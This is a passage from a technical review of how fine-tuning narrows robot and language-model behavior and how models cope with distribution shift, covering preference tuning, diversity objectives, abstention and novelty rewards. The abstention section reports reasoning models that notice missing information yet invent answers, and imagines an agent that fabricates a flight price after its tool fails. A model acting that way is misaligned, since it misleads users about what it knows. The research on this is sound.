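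### Steering a robot with preferences

All of those experiments used task rewards. *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) instead fine-tuned diffusion policies on preferences, using a variant of DPO. DPO requires the probability of each action under the policy, which is hard to compute for a diffusion policy because each action comes from a series of denoising steps. *RoDiF* treats the whole series as a single decision and adds up the log-probabilities of its steps. It also tolerates some wrong labels by requiring the policy to agree with most of the comparisons, not all.

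The preferences came from a rule, not from people's judgments. For each task, Vatsa and colleagues chose a preferred solution, recorded some runs that used it and some that did not, and labeled every run in the first group as better than every run in the second. For the obstacle field, 20 runs of each kind gave 400 comparisons. With no labels corrupted, the results were:

| Task | Preferred solution | Success before and after | Runs using the preferred solution, before and after |
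|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a field of obstacles | Pass on the left | 78% → 88% | 20% → 88% |
| Push blocks to targets | Red block to red target | 58% → 53% | 20% → 68% |
| Sort blocks into boxes | Red first, then blue | 82% → 84% | 23% → 38% |
| Stack three blocks | Red, blue, green | 23% → 29% | 26% → 52% |
| Align a hollow box | Push from inside | 5% → 12% | 82% → 90% |

On four of the tasks, the base policy used the preferred solution less than half the time. Preference fine-tuning can therefore make a rarer behavior more common if the labels favor it, rather than amplifying what the base policy already does most.

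Preference fine-tuning can also displace the behavior that used to dominate. In the obstacle field, the success rate and the share of left-hand runs were equal after fine-tuning, and they stayed equal when 20% or 30% of the labels were wrong. Nearly every successful run therefore seems to have passed on the left, although most of the base policy's runs had not. Vatsa and colleagues did not test the consequences of this narrowing, such as whether the robot could still pass on the right if something blocked the left.

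With the KL penalty weight β set to 1, the policy kept its old solution. At very small values of β, its movements became rough and it hit obstacles. A value of 0.1 worked best on this task.

The method might do much less for a very rare fallback behavior. Raising the probability of passing on the left from 20% to 88% multiplies the odds by about 29. The same multiplication would raise a probability of one in 10,000 to only 0.3%. Developers also need recordings of the behavior they want, which are hard to collect if the robot almost never produces it.

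### Training under the altered conditions

Longhini and colleagues tested a steered policy with and without the mutual-information bonus on the four-legged robot, which had noisy sensors and a disabled leg joint. They counted a run as a success if the robot reached any of the four goals.

| Policy | Noisy sensors: success | Noisy sensors: goals covered | Disabled joint: success | Disabled joint: goals covered |
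|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 32% | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| Steering | 100% | 1 | 98% | 1 |
| Steering with bonus | 96% | 4 | 69% | 2 |

The single-goal policy succeeded more often in both experiments. Both steered policies had already trained with the noise or damage, so this is not strong evidence against variety. During training, the single-goal policy had time to find a goal it could reach with a disabled joint and learn to walk there. The experiments do show that the bonus preserves variety when training conditions are difficult.

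The 69% figure also understates what the varied policy could do, because it comes from choosing codes at random. With the disabled joint, the policy's success rates for the four goals were 2%, 92%, 79% and 98%. A robot that tried each code and kept the best one would do about as well as the single-goal policy. Variety can help when a system can try again, but these tests didn't let the robot choose between its solutions.

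The base policy was the only one that had not trained under the altered conditions. It succeeded 41% of the time in ordinary conditions, 32% with noisy sensors and 5% with a disabled joint. With the disabled joint, it still headed for all four goals fairly evenly (an entropy of 0.90 out of 1), but it almost never reached them. Having four ways of walking offers little protection if they all depend on the same joint. However, the base policy was weak even in ordinary conditions, so this result is little evidence about a policy with four good ways of walking.

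### A map of gaits for a damaged robot

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) is the classic demonstration that a repertoire can help with unforeseen damage. Cully, Clune and colleagues gave a real six-legged robot a large collection of gaits, damaged it, and measured how quickly it learned to walk again.

An algorithm called MAP-Elites built the collection of gaits in simulation. Each gait has 36 adjustable parameters, but the algorithm sorts gaits only by the share of time that each of the robot's six legs spends on the ground. Rounding each of these six numbers to one of five values gives 15,625 possible cells. The algorithm repeatedly takes a stored gait, changes it at random and simulates the result. It stores the new gait in its cell if the cell is empty or the gait already there is slower. The finished collection held about 13,000 gaits. Building it required simulating millions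 of gaits, but engineers need to do this only once for each robot design.

A gait only has to outperform the others in its own cell of the map, so the best gait that barely uses the left middle leg is kept even if it is much slower than the best gait overall. Ordinary reward training would discard that gait, although the robot needs it if the leg breaks.

When the robot's speed drops, it starts a search:

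1. It picks a promising gait from the map, balancing predicted speed against how uncertain the prediction is.
2. It tries the gait and measures its actual speed with an onboard camera.
3. It updates its predictions for that gait and for similar ones. If a gait that relies on a broken leg fails, the predictions for others that rely on the same leg also fall.
4. It stops once a tested gait reaches more than 90% of the best speed still predicted anywhere in the map.

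Cully and colleagues ran 40 trials of this search in each condition and compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait:

| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | Median after search (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

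With the four kinds of damage, the robot typically needed 8 attempts and 66 seconds to find a working gait. A robot arm with eight joints also recovered from 14 kinds of damage, usually in under 30 seconds and fewer than 10 attempts. Without the map, a similar search that adjusted the 36 gait parameters directly found no working gait.

This is strong evidence that a stored repertoire can help a machine survive damage its designers did not plan for, if it can try several behaviors and measure the results. It is much weaker evidence about fine-tuned neural networks. The map stores each gait separately, so improving one doesn't alter another, whereas a neural network's behaviors share weights. The map also systematically covers the possible patterns of leg use, while a policy trained by imitation contains only the solutions its demonstrators happened to use.

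### Several policies in one network

Kumar and colleagues showed that a single network can hold a small repertoire. Their method, *SMERL*, uses the same kind of codes and classifier as Behavioral Mode Discovery, but it trains from scratch and pays the bonus only when an attempt is nearly as good as the best known one:

reward = r + α·[log q(z|s) − log p(z)] if the total return is at least R* − ε, and r otherwise

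R* is the return of an ordinary agent trained on the same task. In the main experiments, ε was 10% of R* and α was 10. The condition prevents the agent from earning a bonus for behaviors that are merely strange, but it also limits which fallbacks the agent keeps. Of the robot arm's routes A, B and C, which earn 1, 0.8 and 0.2, only A qualifies for a bonus when ε is 10%. B qualifies once ε reaches 20%, and C once it reaches 80%.

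Kumar and colleagues' theory has the same limit. It covers only changes where the new best behavior moves the robot the same way in the original and changed environments, and scores within ε of the best in the original one. For example, it covers a wall across one of two similar paths, but not a change that requires a behavior with a very low training reward.

They trained simulated two-legged walkers, one-legged hoppers and "cheetahs", each with five codes. Then they added obstacles of different heights, applied a sudden force to a joint for five time steps, or switched off some of the motors for up to 100 steps. The agent tried each code once and kept the best. The following scores all come from a single training run. For each change, they compare the code that did best in training with the code that did best under that change. Higher scores are better, and the cheetah's scores are negative.

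| Change | Code that did best in training | Best of the five codes |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, obstacle of height 0.5 | −68.5 | −68.5 |
| Cheetah, force of 300 | −424.1 | −222.7 |
| Walker, obstacle of height 0.4 | 500.4 | 613.5 |
| Walker, force of 50 | 787.6 | 787.6 |
| Hopper, force of 90 | 191.0 | 635.2 |

The benefit of a fallback is clearest in the hopper. The code that was best in training lost more than two-thirds of its score under the strong force, while another code that was slightly worse in training was almost unaffected. But in two of the five rows, switching did not help because the usual behavior was still the best.

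An agent with five codes also gets five attempts, which could help even without deliberate variety. Kumar and colleagues controlled for this by training an ordinary agent with five codes and no bonus. It generally did better than an agent with one policy, so some of the benefit came from the extra attempts. SMERL did at least as well as both under every kind of change, which suggests that deliberate variety also helps. All the methods failed on most tasks when the changes were large.

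Practice with disturbances partly substituted for variety. Another agent in the comparison had a single policy but trained against an opponent that pushed it. It handled sudden forces and motor failures better than the ordinary single-policy agent but handled obstacles worse. This is consistent with practice helping mainly with the kinds of change it includes, while a repertoire may also help with other kinds.

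The comparison slightly favors SMERL because Kumar and colleagues chose its settings by testing a cheetah on an obstacle of height 0.2, so the obstacle tests were not entirely unforeseen. They also found that robustness depended noticeably on ε, which would be hard to choose without knowing what changes to expect.

### Fine-tuning for variety and then moving the start

To connect these results with fine-tuning, researchers need to fine-tune a pretrained policy with and without an objective that rewards varied behavior, then test it under changed conditions without further training. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) did this in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, using agents in grid worlds. The agents move between rooms, open doors and pick up objects to follow instructions such as going to a red ball. They first learned from expert demonstrations, then practiced on 50 fixed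 combinations of layout and instruction.

The method, *polychromic PPO*, changes PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, so that it scores attempts in sets of four. The score of a set is

average reward × diversity

where diversity is the share of attempts that differ in which rooms the agent visited, and counts as zero if all four visited the same rooms. If a success earns 1, four successes through the same rooms score 0. Four successes with two different patterns of rooms score 0.5, and so do two successes and two failures with four different patterns. All the attempts in a set receive the same training signal, so an unsuccessful attempt can become more likely if it adds variety.

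This preserves even behaviors that earn no reward in training, but it can make the agent fail much more often. Suppose an agent has only two routes and only the left one works. If it goes left with probability p, the expected score of a set is 0.5·(p − p⁴), which is highest at p = 0.63. An agent that followed this objective alone would take the route that never works in 37% of its attempts. Polychromic PPO avoids many of these failures because it applies the objective only at certain points in each attempt and uses ordinary PPO elsewhere.

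For the test, Hamid and colleagues started the fine-tuned agents at ten random positions in each room that the pretrained agent sometimes visited. The table gives success rates from the usual start and the shifted starts. REINFORCE is a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm without a variety objective.

| Task | Pretrained | REINFORCE | PPO | Polychromic PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goto | 34% → 30% | 73% → 41% | 46% → 21% | 80% → 61% |
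| Pickup | 21% → 15% | 40% → 22% | 33% → 13% | 63% → 33% |
| Synthseq | 20% → 20% | 45% → 19% | 32% → 17% | 47% → 31% |
| Bosslevel | 21% → 24% | 33% → 23% | 39% → 27% | 45% → 34% |
| Four Rooms | 70% → 65% | 90% → 83% | 89% → 15% | 92% → 89% |

PPO's results fit the hypothesis well. Fine-tuning improved the agent on all five tasks from the usual start, but from the shifted starts the fine-tuned agent did worse than the pretrained one on four of them. In Four Rooms, the fine-tuned agent's success rate was 89% with the usual start and 15% with the shifted starts. The pretrained agent still succeeded 65% of the time with the shifted starts, so fine-tuning had clearly damaged an ability that the agent had before.

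However, REINFORCE also had no variety objective, and it beat the pretrained agent from the shifted starts on three tasks and trailed it by about one percentage point on the other two. Fine-tuning for reward alone can therefore improve performance in new conditions. Part of PPO's failure must have a more specific cause than the lack of a variety objective, such as how the algorithm updates the policy or the settings used.

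Polychromic PPO did best on every task after the shift, but it was also the best or close to the best from the usual start. Averaged over the five tasks, it led REINFORCE by 9 percentage points before the shift and 12 after it, so most of its lead reflects a better agent in general, not a special advantage in new conditions. The fairest comparison is on tasks where the two were about equally good before the shift. On Synthseq, they were within two points before the shift, and polychromic PPO led by 11 after it. In Four Rooms, they were within three points before the shift, and polychromic PPO led by six after it.

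Hamid and colleagues also gave the algorithms a bonus for rarely used actions, which encourages exploration without rewarding varied solutions. On Synthseq, the bonus raised REINFORCE's success rate on the shifted starts from 19% to 26%, closing more than half of the gap. But it lowered PPO's success rate on four of the five tasks, so extra exploration doesn't reliably help.

A further problem is that polychromic PPO changes the agents' experience as well as their objective. In each round of training, it records eight attempts, picks two points along each one, and starts eight new attempts from each point, so 128 of its 136 attempts begin partway through the task. The other algorithms had the same number of attempts but did not use this branching. An agent that often starts in the middle of a task gets more practice at continuing from unusual positions, which is very close to what the test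 measured.

The definition of diversity adds to the problem, because the objective rewards agents for visiting different rooms and the test then starts them in different rooms. An agent could do well because it had practiced in those rooms, even if it knew only one way to finish the task from each. Such an agent would have wider experience but no fallback behaviors, and it might get stuck if someone locked a door on its usual path.

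Tests with many attempts at each training task give somewhat better evidence that the agents trained with polychromic PPO kept several solutions. The success rates of REINFORCE and PPO leveled off after about 20 attempts and ended up below the pretrained agent's. Polychromic PPO's success rate kept rising until about 80 attempts and matched or exceeded the pretrained agent's at almost every number of attempts. But these tests used the training conditions, so they don't show that the extra solutions caused the better results from new starts.

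Two more training runs could help separate the explanations. One would give ordinary PPO the same branching attempts without the diversity term, and the other would keep the diversity term but start every attempt from the usual place. Locking doors on the agents' usual paths would then test for fallbacks more directly than moving the start. The branching method requires returning an agent to an earlier point to try again, which is easy in a grid world but much harder with a real robot.

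## Fine-tuned language models tested outside their training conditions

Researchers usually test language models under distribution shift by changing the input, for example by giving news articles to a model that learned to summarize Reddit posts. The model's usual method still works on news, so such a test measures how well that method transfers and rarely forces the model to use another. Questions with no answer come closer to requiring a different method, because answering, the model's usual response, is always wrong.

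### From Reddit posts to news articles

In a 2023 study, Kirk and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA to summarize Reddit posts. They compared supervised fine-tuning, RLHF with β = 0.05, and *best-of-16 sampling*, in which the supervised model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one. They tested all three on Reddit posts and news articles, and GPT-4 judged whether each summary was better than a human-written reference.

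Models trained with RLHF summarized both Reddit posts and news articles better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning. But performance fell by about the same amount under both methods when the text changed from Reddit to news, so RLHF seems to have improved summarization in general without making the models more robust to the change.

The evidence that RLHF models lose less performance under large shifts comes from a different task, following instructions. Kirk and colleagues tested existing models on instructions like those in training, a mixed collection from other sources, and instructions with several linked steps. The supervised and RLHF models lost about the same amount of performance on the mixed collection, but the RLHF model lost much less on the multi-step instructions, which were furthest from the training data.

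Kirk and colleagues' evidence that RLHF reduces variety comes from summarization, where they sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. They also trained OPT, another open language model, and for the largest version, with 6.7 billion parameters, variety in meaning was 0.06 after RLHF and 0.45 after supervised fine-tuning. On the instruction task, their initial experiments found no meaningful difference in variety, possibly because their measures suit short texts better than long ones. RLHF therefore clearly narrowed the model on summarization, but the task where it clearly helped with a large shift was instruction following. In further tests with OPT, the narrower RLHF models did generalize better than supervised ones to Reddit posts of a different length, mood or topic, but those shifts were mild. The study is thus weaker evidence that narrow models can be robust than its abstract suggests.

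Part of RLHF's advantage on news may come from using GPT-4 as the judge. For 25 news articles, GPT-4 chose the RLHF summary over the reference 24% of the time and the supervised summary over the reference only 8% of the time, while people chose each of them over the reference 30% of the time. The sample is far too small to settle the matter.

Best-of-16 sampling helps show whether variety is useful, because it leaves the supervised model's weights unchanged and uses a reward model to choose among 16 varied outputs. On summarization, it beat RLHF on both Reddit posts and news. This was possible because the reward model still worked on news, where it agreed with people's choices 71.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% on Reddit. On the instruction task, RLHF beat best-of-16 on every test set. A varied model can therefore outperform a narrowed one in new conditions if there is a way to identify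 its best output, though here it had to generate 16 answers for each one used.

Kirk and colleagues also tried to recover variety by strengthening the KL penalty, testing values of its coefficient β from 0.01 to 1. Stronger penalties gave *less* varied summaries and generally worse ones. The formula for the optimal policy predicts the opposite, so training had probably not come close to the optimum. Developers therefore can't rely on β alone to protect a model's repertoire.

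### Gaps and absolute scores

A fine-tuned model can do well in new conditions and still do much worse there than in its training domain. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured both performance in the new domain and the drop from the training domain, using pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B. They compared supervised fine-tuning with five preference methods: DPO, the related methods KTO and ORPO, and PPO and GRPO with a reward model. The shifts were from Reddit posts to news, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from requests about cybercrime to requests about violence.

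The table shows how often another language model, GPT-5-nano, preferred Llama's summaries to the human references. All the preference methods trained on Reddit data started from the supervised Reddit model.

| Training | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| Supervised, Reddit | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| DPO, Reddit | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| GRPO, Reddit | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
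| PPO, Reddit | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| DPO, synthetic news data | 95.8% | 78.5% | 17.3 |
| GRPO, synthetic news data | 87.2% | 80.2% | 7.0 |

The three preference methods trained on Reddit data scored within two points of one another on news. This weakens the conclusion Karouzos and colleagues draw from the gaps, that DPO specializes too much in its training domain and that GRPO prevents this. DPO has a large gap because it did so well on Reddit, where it beat GRPO by 27 points. PPO has a negative gap partly because it made the model worse at summarizing Reddit posts than the supervised model it started from.

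The gap indicates how much a model's performance depends on its training conditions, while the absolute score indicates how well it performs in the new ones. The absolute score matters most when choosing a model to summarize news. Testing whether fine-tuning has eroded an ability requires comparing the models before and after fine-tuning under the new conditions. Llama's score on news rose from 16.0% to 58.1% with DPO, so these results show no sign of erosion. Even the base model has a gap of 29 points, which fine-tuning on Reddit can't have caused.

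The base model is a weak baseline because a purely pretrained model often doesn't follow a request to summarize. The supervised model is a fairer comparison, and the DPO model beat it by 22 points on news even though the DPO model's outputs varied much less in meaning (0.24, compared with 0.46 for the supervised model).

The models with the least variety had some of the highest scores on news. Karouzos and colleagues made the synthetic data by having a larger model respond to prompts from the new domain and treating those responses as better than the original human ones. After training on this data, the DPO, KTO and ORPO models had variety scores of only 0.07 to 0.08 but scored between 78.5% and 83.0% on news.

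These models had trained on news, however, so their scores are not evidence of how a narrow model handles unfamiliar text. A control experiment separates the effect of training on news from that of a better teacher. When the larger model wrote the DPO training data for Reddit posts instead, the news score rose only from 58.1% to 62.9%. Switching the synthetic data to news raised it to 78.5%, so most of the improvement came from training on news. A tenth of the synthetic data worked about as well as all of it.

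The loss of variety also did not seem to cause the improvement. The GRPO model trained on synthetic news data kept a variety of 0.25, about three times the DPO model's, and scored slightly higher.

The judge also could not penalize similarity between summaries, because it saw only one at a time. The DPO model trained on synthetic data described a Greek island, food trends and football technology in nearly the same way, starting with "The article discusses". About 10% of its summaries followed this template, close to the teacher's rate. Only about 0.2% of the human references did. This repetition would be a problem for a newspaper that published hundreds of summaries, even if someone reading just one might not mind.

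Preference fine-tuning on engineering questions changed Llama's score on cooking questions little, from 61.4% before fine-tuning to 61.5% after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to penalize answers in the style of the wrong field, the DPO model's score fell to 57.6%. Its answer to a question about why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey was that they stop the bird from sticking and the fat from smoking or catching fire, while the base model's answer was that they flavor the gravy. The DPO model had carried the style of engineering answers into cooking, but the drop of about four points is modest.

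One safety result is more worrying. Supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data taught Olmo to respond safely to 95.6% of requests about violence, according to an automatic moderation tool. DPO on the same data then lowered this to 63.1%. KTO and ORPO kept it above 95%, and Llama did not lose its safe responses under DPO. Preference fine-tuning can therefore damage a useful behavior that an earlier stage taught, depending on the method and the model.

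### Adapting to examples in the prompt

A system in a new situation sometimes gets examples of what it should do. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuned language models use such examples as well as pretrained models do. In a typical test, the prompt contains one person's answers to several survey questions, and the model has to predict that person's next answer. To do well, it has to override its default predictions and adapt to the person, an ability the paper calls *in-context steerability*.

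Sorensen and colleagues compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tried three prompt formats with each instruction-tuned model and kept the best result. Accuracy was significantly lower after instruction tuning in 35 of 76 comparisons and higher in 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what instruction-tuned models are trained to do.

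The decline was specific to tasks where the examples should override the models' default predictions. The same models did not get worse at using examples in general. On eight standard tests of knowledge and ability, their accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2.

Much of the damage is to the probabilities the models assign to answers rather than to their first choices. On questions from the World Values Survey, Gemma's accuracy fell only slightly, from 42.1% to 40.4%. But its average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10, so the typical probability it gave to a person's actual answer fell from about 22% to under 2%. The average difference between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 1.5 to 22 percentage points. The instruction-tuned Gemma still ranked the answers about as well as before, but it put nearly all its probability on one of them. Llama changed much less, and its typical probability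 fell from about 21% to 17%.

This matters for a system that can retry, because an answer with a 22% probability takes about five attempts to find on average, and one with a 2% probability takes about 50. The finding also concerns competence under a new target, so it is more relevant to distribution shift than a count of different outputs.

The comparison covers whole training recipes, so it can't show how much of the harm came from preference fine-tuning. As with Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning may account for much of it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the cause may be too much training on tasks with one right answer.

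*Spectrum tuning*, their remedy, shows that fine-tuning doesn't have to cause the problem. It is supervised fine-tuning on tasks with many valid outputs, such as individuals' opinions, random draws and poems in a given form. Each training sequence contains a description followed by several examples from the same source, and the model learns to predict each example from the description and the earlier examples. On new tasks, the resulting models matched the pretrained models' accuracy in 10 of 15 comparisons, beat it in 3 and fell short in 2.

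Tuned models were also more useful than pretrained ones when the prompt contained no examples. Sorensen and colleagues asked for 100 outputs on each of 22 tasks where a program could check validity. Fewer than 20% of the pretrained models' outputs were valid. The instruction-tuned models exceeded 70% but often repeated themselves, so the instruction-tuned Gemma produced only about 6 different valid outputs per task. Spectrum tuning raised this to about 40. The pretrained models' wide range was therefore a usable repertoire only when the prompt included examples.

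Spectrum tuning also repaired the damage in models that had already been instruction-tuned. Training on about 39,000 sequences reduced their loss on the multiple-choice tasks from 2.62 times that of the standard spectrum-tuned models to 1.08 times, slightly below the pretrained models' 1.19.

### Declining to answer as a fallback

Language models can *abstain* as a fallback on almost any question, by saying they don't know or asking for missing information. Abstaining is never the best response during training if every training problem has a solution, but it becomes the right one when a problem leaves out a fact needed to solve it. Researchers can create this shift cleanly by deleting a necessary fact from an ordinary problem.

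Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes models abstain less often. They trained four models with up to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition math problems and instructed the models to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, while a wrong answer or an abstention earned 0, so a guess with any chance of being right had a higher expected reward than abstaining.

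Training reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on unanswerable word problems from 30% to 8%. Across four models and three sets of unanswerable questions, 9 of the 12 refusal rates after training were 2% or less. Training suppressed a fallback that was already unreliable, since the models' average refusal rates beforehand were between 0% and about 20%.

Shi and colleagues made abstention common by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarding refusals on those. Llama 3.1 8B then refused 79% of the unanswerable word problems, compared with none after ordinary training. The smallest model barely changed until 30% of the training problems were unanswerable. The models also became somewhat worse at solvable problems. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school math and from 57% to 50% on problems from a harder competition.

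Refusals also increased outside math, where the same Qwen model refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 9% after ordinary training. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. But all their answerable test questions were about math, so the factual result doesn't show whether the model recognizes unanswerable questions or refuses nearly all factual questions.

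Robotics research suggests this concern is justified. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested models that answer questions about what a robot sees. After supervised fine-tuning on when to abstain, the models relied mainly on the wording of the question and gave the same response when the scene changed. Simple classifiers that saw only the text did just as well. A fallback that depends on familiar wording could fail when a question about a new situation is worded differently.

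Newer studies suggest that models often notice missing information but answer anyway. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned models from the same six families. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, and the gap was larger than in the instruction-tuned models, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. The reasoning models had usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their written reasoning, but they kept going.

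Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning training. That is plausible, but the paired models also differ in their data and other parts of their training. Preference fine-tuning is unlikely to explain the difference, since instruction-tuned models such as Olmo 3 Instruct commonly go through it too.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested people, who recognized unanswerable questions more accurately than any of the reasoning models. The people had an easier task, because they saw examples of answerable and unanswerable questions and chose between two labels, while the models had to write a response. When the researchers trained four models with a reward that discouraged further reasoning once a model had settled whether information was missing, abstention improved by an average of 14.7% and the reasoning became 44% shorter.

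Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, needed much less training. They tested Qwen3-4B on 744 questions, including sets on history and graduate-level science. Even when the model identified a missing premise in its reasoning, it made up an answer more than 40% of the time. They then trained it for ten steps on one unanswerable problem, which asked for the price of a phone call without giving the initial rate. The training target was the response of a frozen copy of the model that had been told it could abstain.

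| Qwen3-4B | Correct on unanswerable questions | Correct on answerable questions | Wrongly abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Two-sentence instruction | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Ten steps on one problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

A single phone problem could hardly have taught the model to find missing premises in history and science, so the ability must largely have been there already. The improvement in abstention depended on the missing fact, since it did not occur when Li and Gu trained on the same problem with the initial rate restored. Unlike Shi and colleagues, they included answerable questions from the other subjects, so their result is better evidence that the model was not just refusing everything.

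A short instruction raised correct abstention from 47% to 75%, so someone who anticipates the problem can often bring the behavior back with little effort. This shows that a system can have a usable fallback and seldom use it. It doesn't establish that fine-tuning had suppressed the ability, because Li and Gu did not test the pretrained model.

General ability alone doesn't seem to be enough for a model to abstain reliably when a question is unanswerable. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that larger models and stronger reasoners did not consistently abstain better. A 3-billion-parameter model trained to abstain and explain what was missing had the best overall results on the paper's own test of unanswerable questions.

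An agent that uses tools often has to do more than abstain. If its flight-search tool starts returning errors, for example, the agent has to notice them, stop relying on the tool and find prices another way, perhaps on an airline's website. The abstention tests cover noticing a problem and stopping, but not finding another method. They do suggest that an agent rewarded in training only for finished answers might notice the errors and still invent a price.

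### Rewarding novelty during training

If narrowing causes poor performance on new problems, then preserving variety during training should improve that performance. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* tested this with EVOL-RL, which builds on a simpler method called TTRL. In TTRL, a model answers the same problem many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. This is a third kind of reward, since it uses neither human preferences nor a checker.

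TTRL can entrench a model's mistakes. If 9 of 16 attempts reach the same wrong answer, training reinforces that answer and makes correct ones rarer. EVOL-RL also favors the majority answer, but it gives higher rewards to reasoning that differs from the other attempts. Rewards range from 0.5 to 1 for majority answers and from −1 to −0.5 for minority answers, depending on how novel the reasoning is, so even the most novel minority answer receives less than any majority answer.

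EVOL-RL also includes an entropy bonus and *asymmetric clipping*. Clipping limits how far one update can change the probability of a word, and the asymmetric version allows larger increases, so rare successes can spread faster. The researchers removed these parts one at a time from the training of Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained on the 2024 problems from AIME, a high-school math competition, and tested on the 2025 problems:

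| | One attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| TTRL | 4.6% | 18.5% |
| EVOL-RL | 17.1% | 42.0% |
| Without the novelty reward | 15.9% | 37.4% |
| Without the entropy bonus | 6.6% | 27.8% |
| Without asymmetric clipping | 8.1% | 31.1% |
| With only the novelty reward | 9.2% | 32.2% |

TTRL is an example of the harm the hypothesis predicts. In an extreme case, with only 30 training problems, the model's success rate on those problems was 16.7% with either one attempt or 16, so extra attempts no longer helped. On new problems, it did worse than the base model, especially with 16 attempts. After TTRL on a large set of math problems, however, the same model scored 6.8% with one attempt and 28.6% with 16, close to the base model on both.

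EVOL-RL did much better than TTRL, but the novelty reward added little once the other parts were in place. The 4.6-point difference at 16 attempts amounts to between one and two of the 30 test problems. But on its own, the novelty reward doubled TTRL's success rate with one attempt. When the researchers trained on 500 other math problems, adding novelty to the other parts raised the score on the 2025 AIME from 11.1% to 16.1% with one attempt and from 34.8% to 41.9% with 16. The parts seem to overlap, so how much novelty adds depends on the training problems and on what else maintains variety.

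Variety may have helped by keeping correct answers in the sample, where they can later become the majority. Among training problems where the majority answer was wrong, the share with at least one correct attempt fell from 45% to 38% under TTRL between steps 40 and 105 of training. Under EVOL-RL, it rose from 45% to 56% over the same steps.

This supports a causal role for variety *during training*, as Fisher's theorem would suggest, but it is much weaker evidence that variety helps when the model is used. EVOL-RL's gain with one attempt must come from learning better answers, while its gain with 16 attempts could come from better answers, more varied ones, or both. Researchers could separate these effects by testing two models on new problems, choosing models that are equally accurate on one attempt but differ in variety.

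The novelty reward may also improve training in ways that have little to do with keeping alternative methods. It measures differences between written solutions, which can differ in wording and still use the same method. In a check on pairs of correct solutions, another language model classified 11% of pairs as using different approaches before training and 22% afterward. This suggests the repertoire grew somewhat, but the check covered only 25 pairs before training and 51 after.

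Tests outside math show smaller benefits. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on math problems and tested it on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, which cover many academic subjects, and BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks:

| | MMLU-Pro, 1 and 4 attempts | SuperGPQA, 1 and 4 attempts | BBEH, 1 and 4 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.3%, 74.5% | 26.5%, 54.1% | 10.4%, 24.0% |
| TTRL | 53.4%, 73.9% | 29.7%, 53.3% | 12.1%, 24.1% |
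| EVOL-RL | 55.3%, 78.5% | 30.2%, 57.0% | 11.5%, 24.9% |

With one attempt, TTRL beat the base model on all three tests despite its narrowing. EVOL-RL scored less than two points higher than TTRL on MMLU-Pro, half a point higher on SuperGPQA and slightly lower on BBEH. EVOL-RL's advantage was larger with four attempts, but multiple-choice tests such as MMLU-Pro exaggerate the value of variety, because a model that spreads its guesses over more options will include the right one more often. On GPQA, a four-option science test the researchers also used, random guessing would succeed within 16 attempts 99% of the time, while the models scored about 73% to 92%.

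## Whether lost behaviors are erased or only made improbable

A behavior that a fine-tuned model no longer shows may still be available in some way. It can be in one of three conditions, which differ in what it takes to bring the behavior back:

| Condition | What brings the behavior back | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Promptable | A different input | Keep the weights fixed, and ask for the behavior or supply its first step |
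| Restorable | A change to the weights, without new training on the behavior | Put back or blend in some of the earlier weights |
| Erased | Learning it again | Retrain the model alongside one that never had the behavior, and see whether both need equally many examples |

Researchers can show that a behavior has survived by finding a prompt that brings it back, but it is harder to show that the behavior is gone, because someone may later find a prompt that works. Putting back all of the base model's weights always restores the behavior, along with the base model's faults, so the weight test is informative only if the model also keeps most of what fine-tuning taught it. Li and Gu came close to running the relearning test. They found that ten training steps on one problem made a model much better at abstaining, but they had no comparison model that lacked the ability.

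### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues designed *verbalized sampling* to get around typicality bias, the tendency of raters to favor familiar text. It changes only the prompt. For example, the user requests five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. They reason that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, which is a familiar joke when the prompt requests one joke but a varied set when it requests a distribution of jokes. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution over US states, the result roughly matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. Direct requests for a state mostly produced California and Texas.

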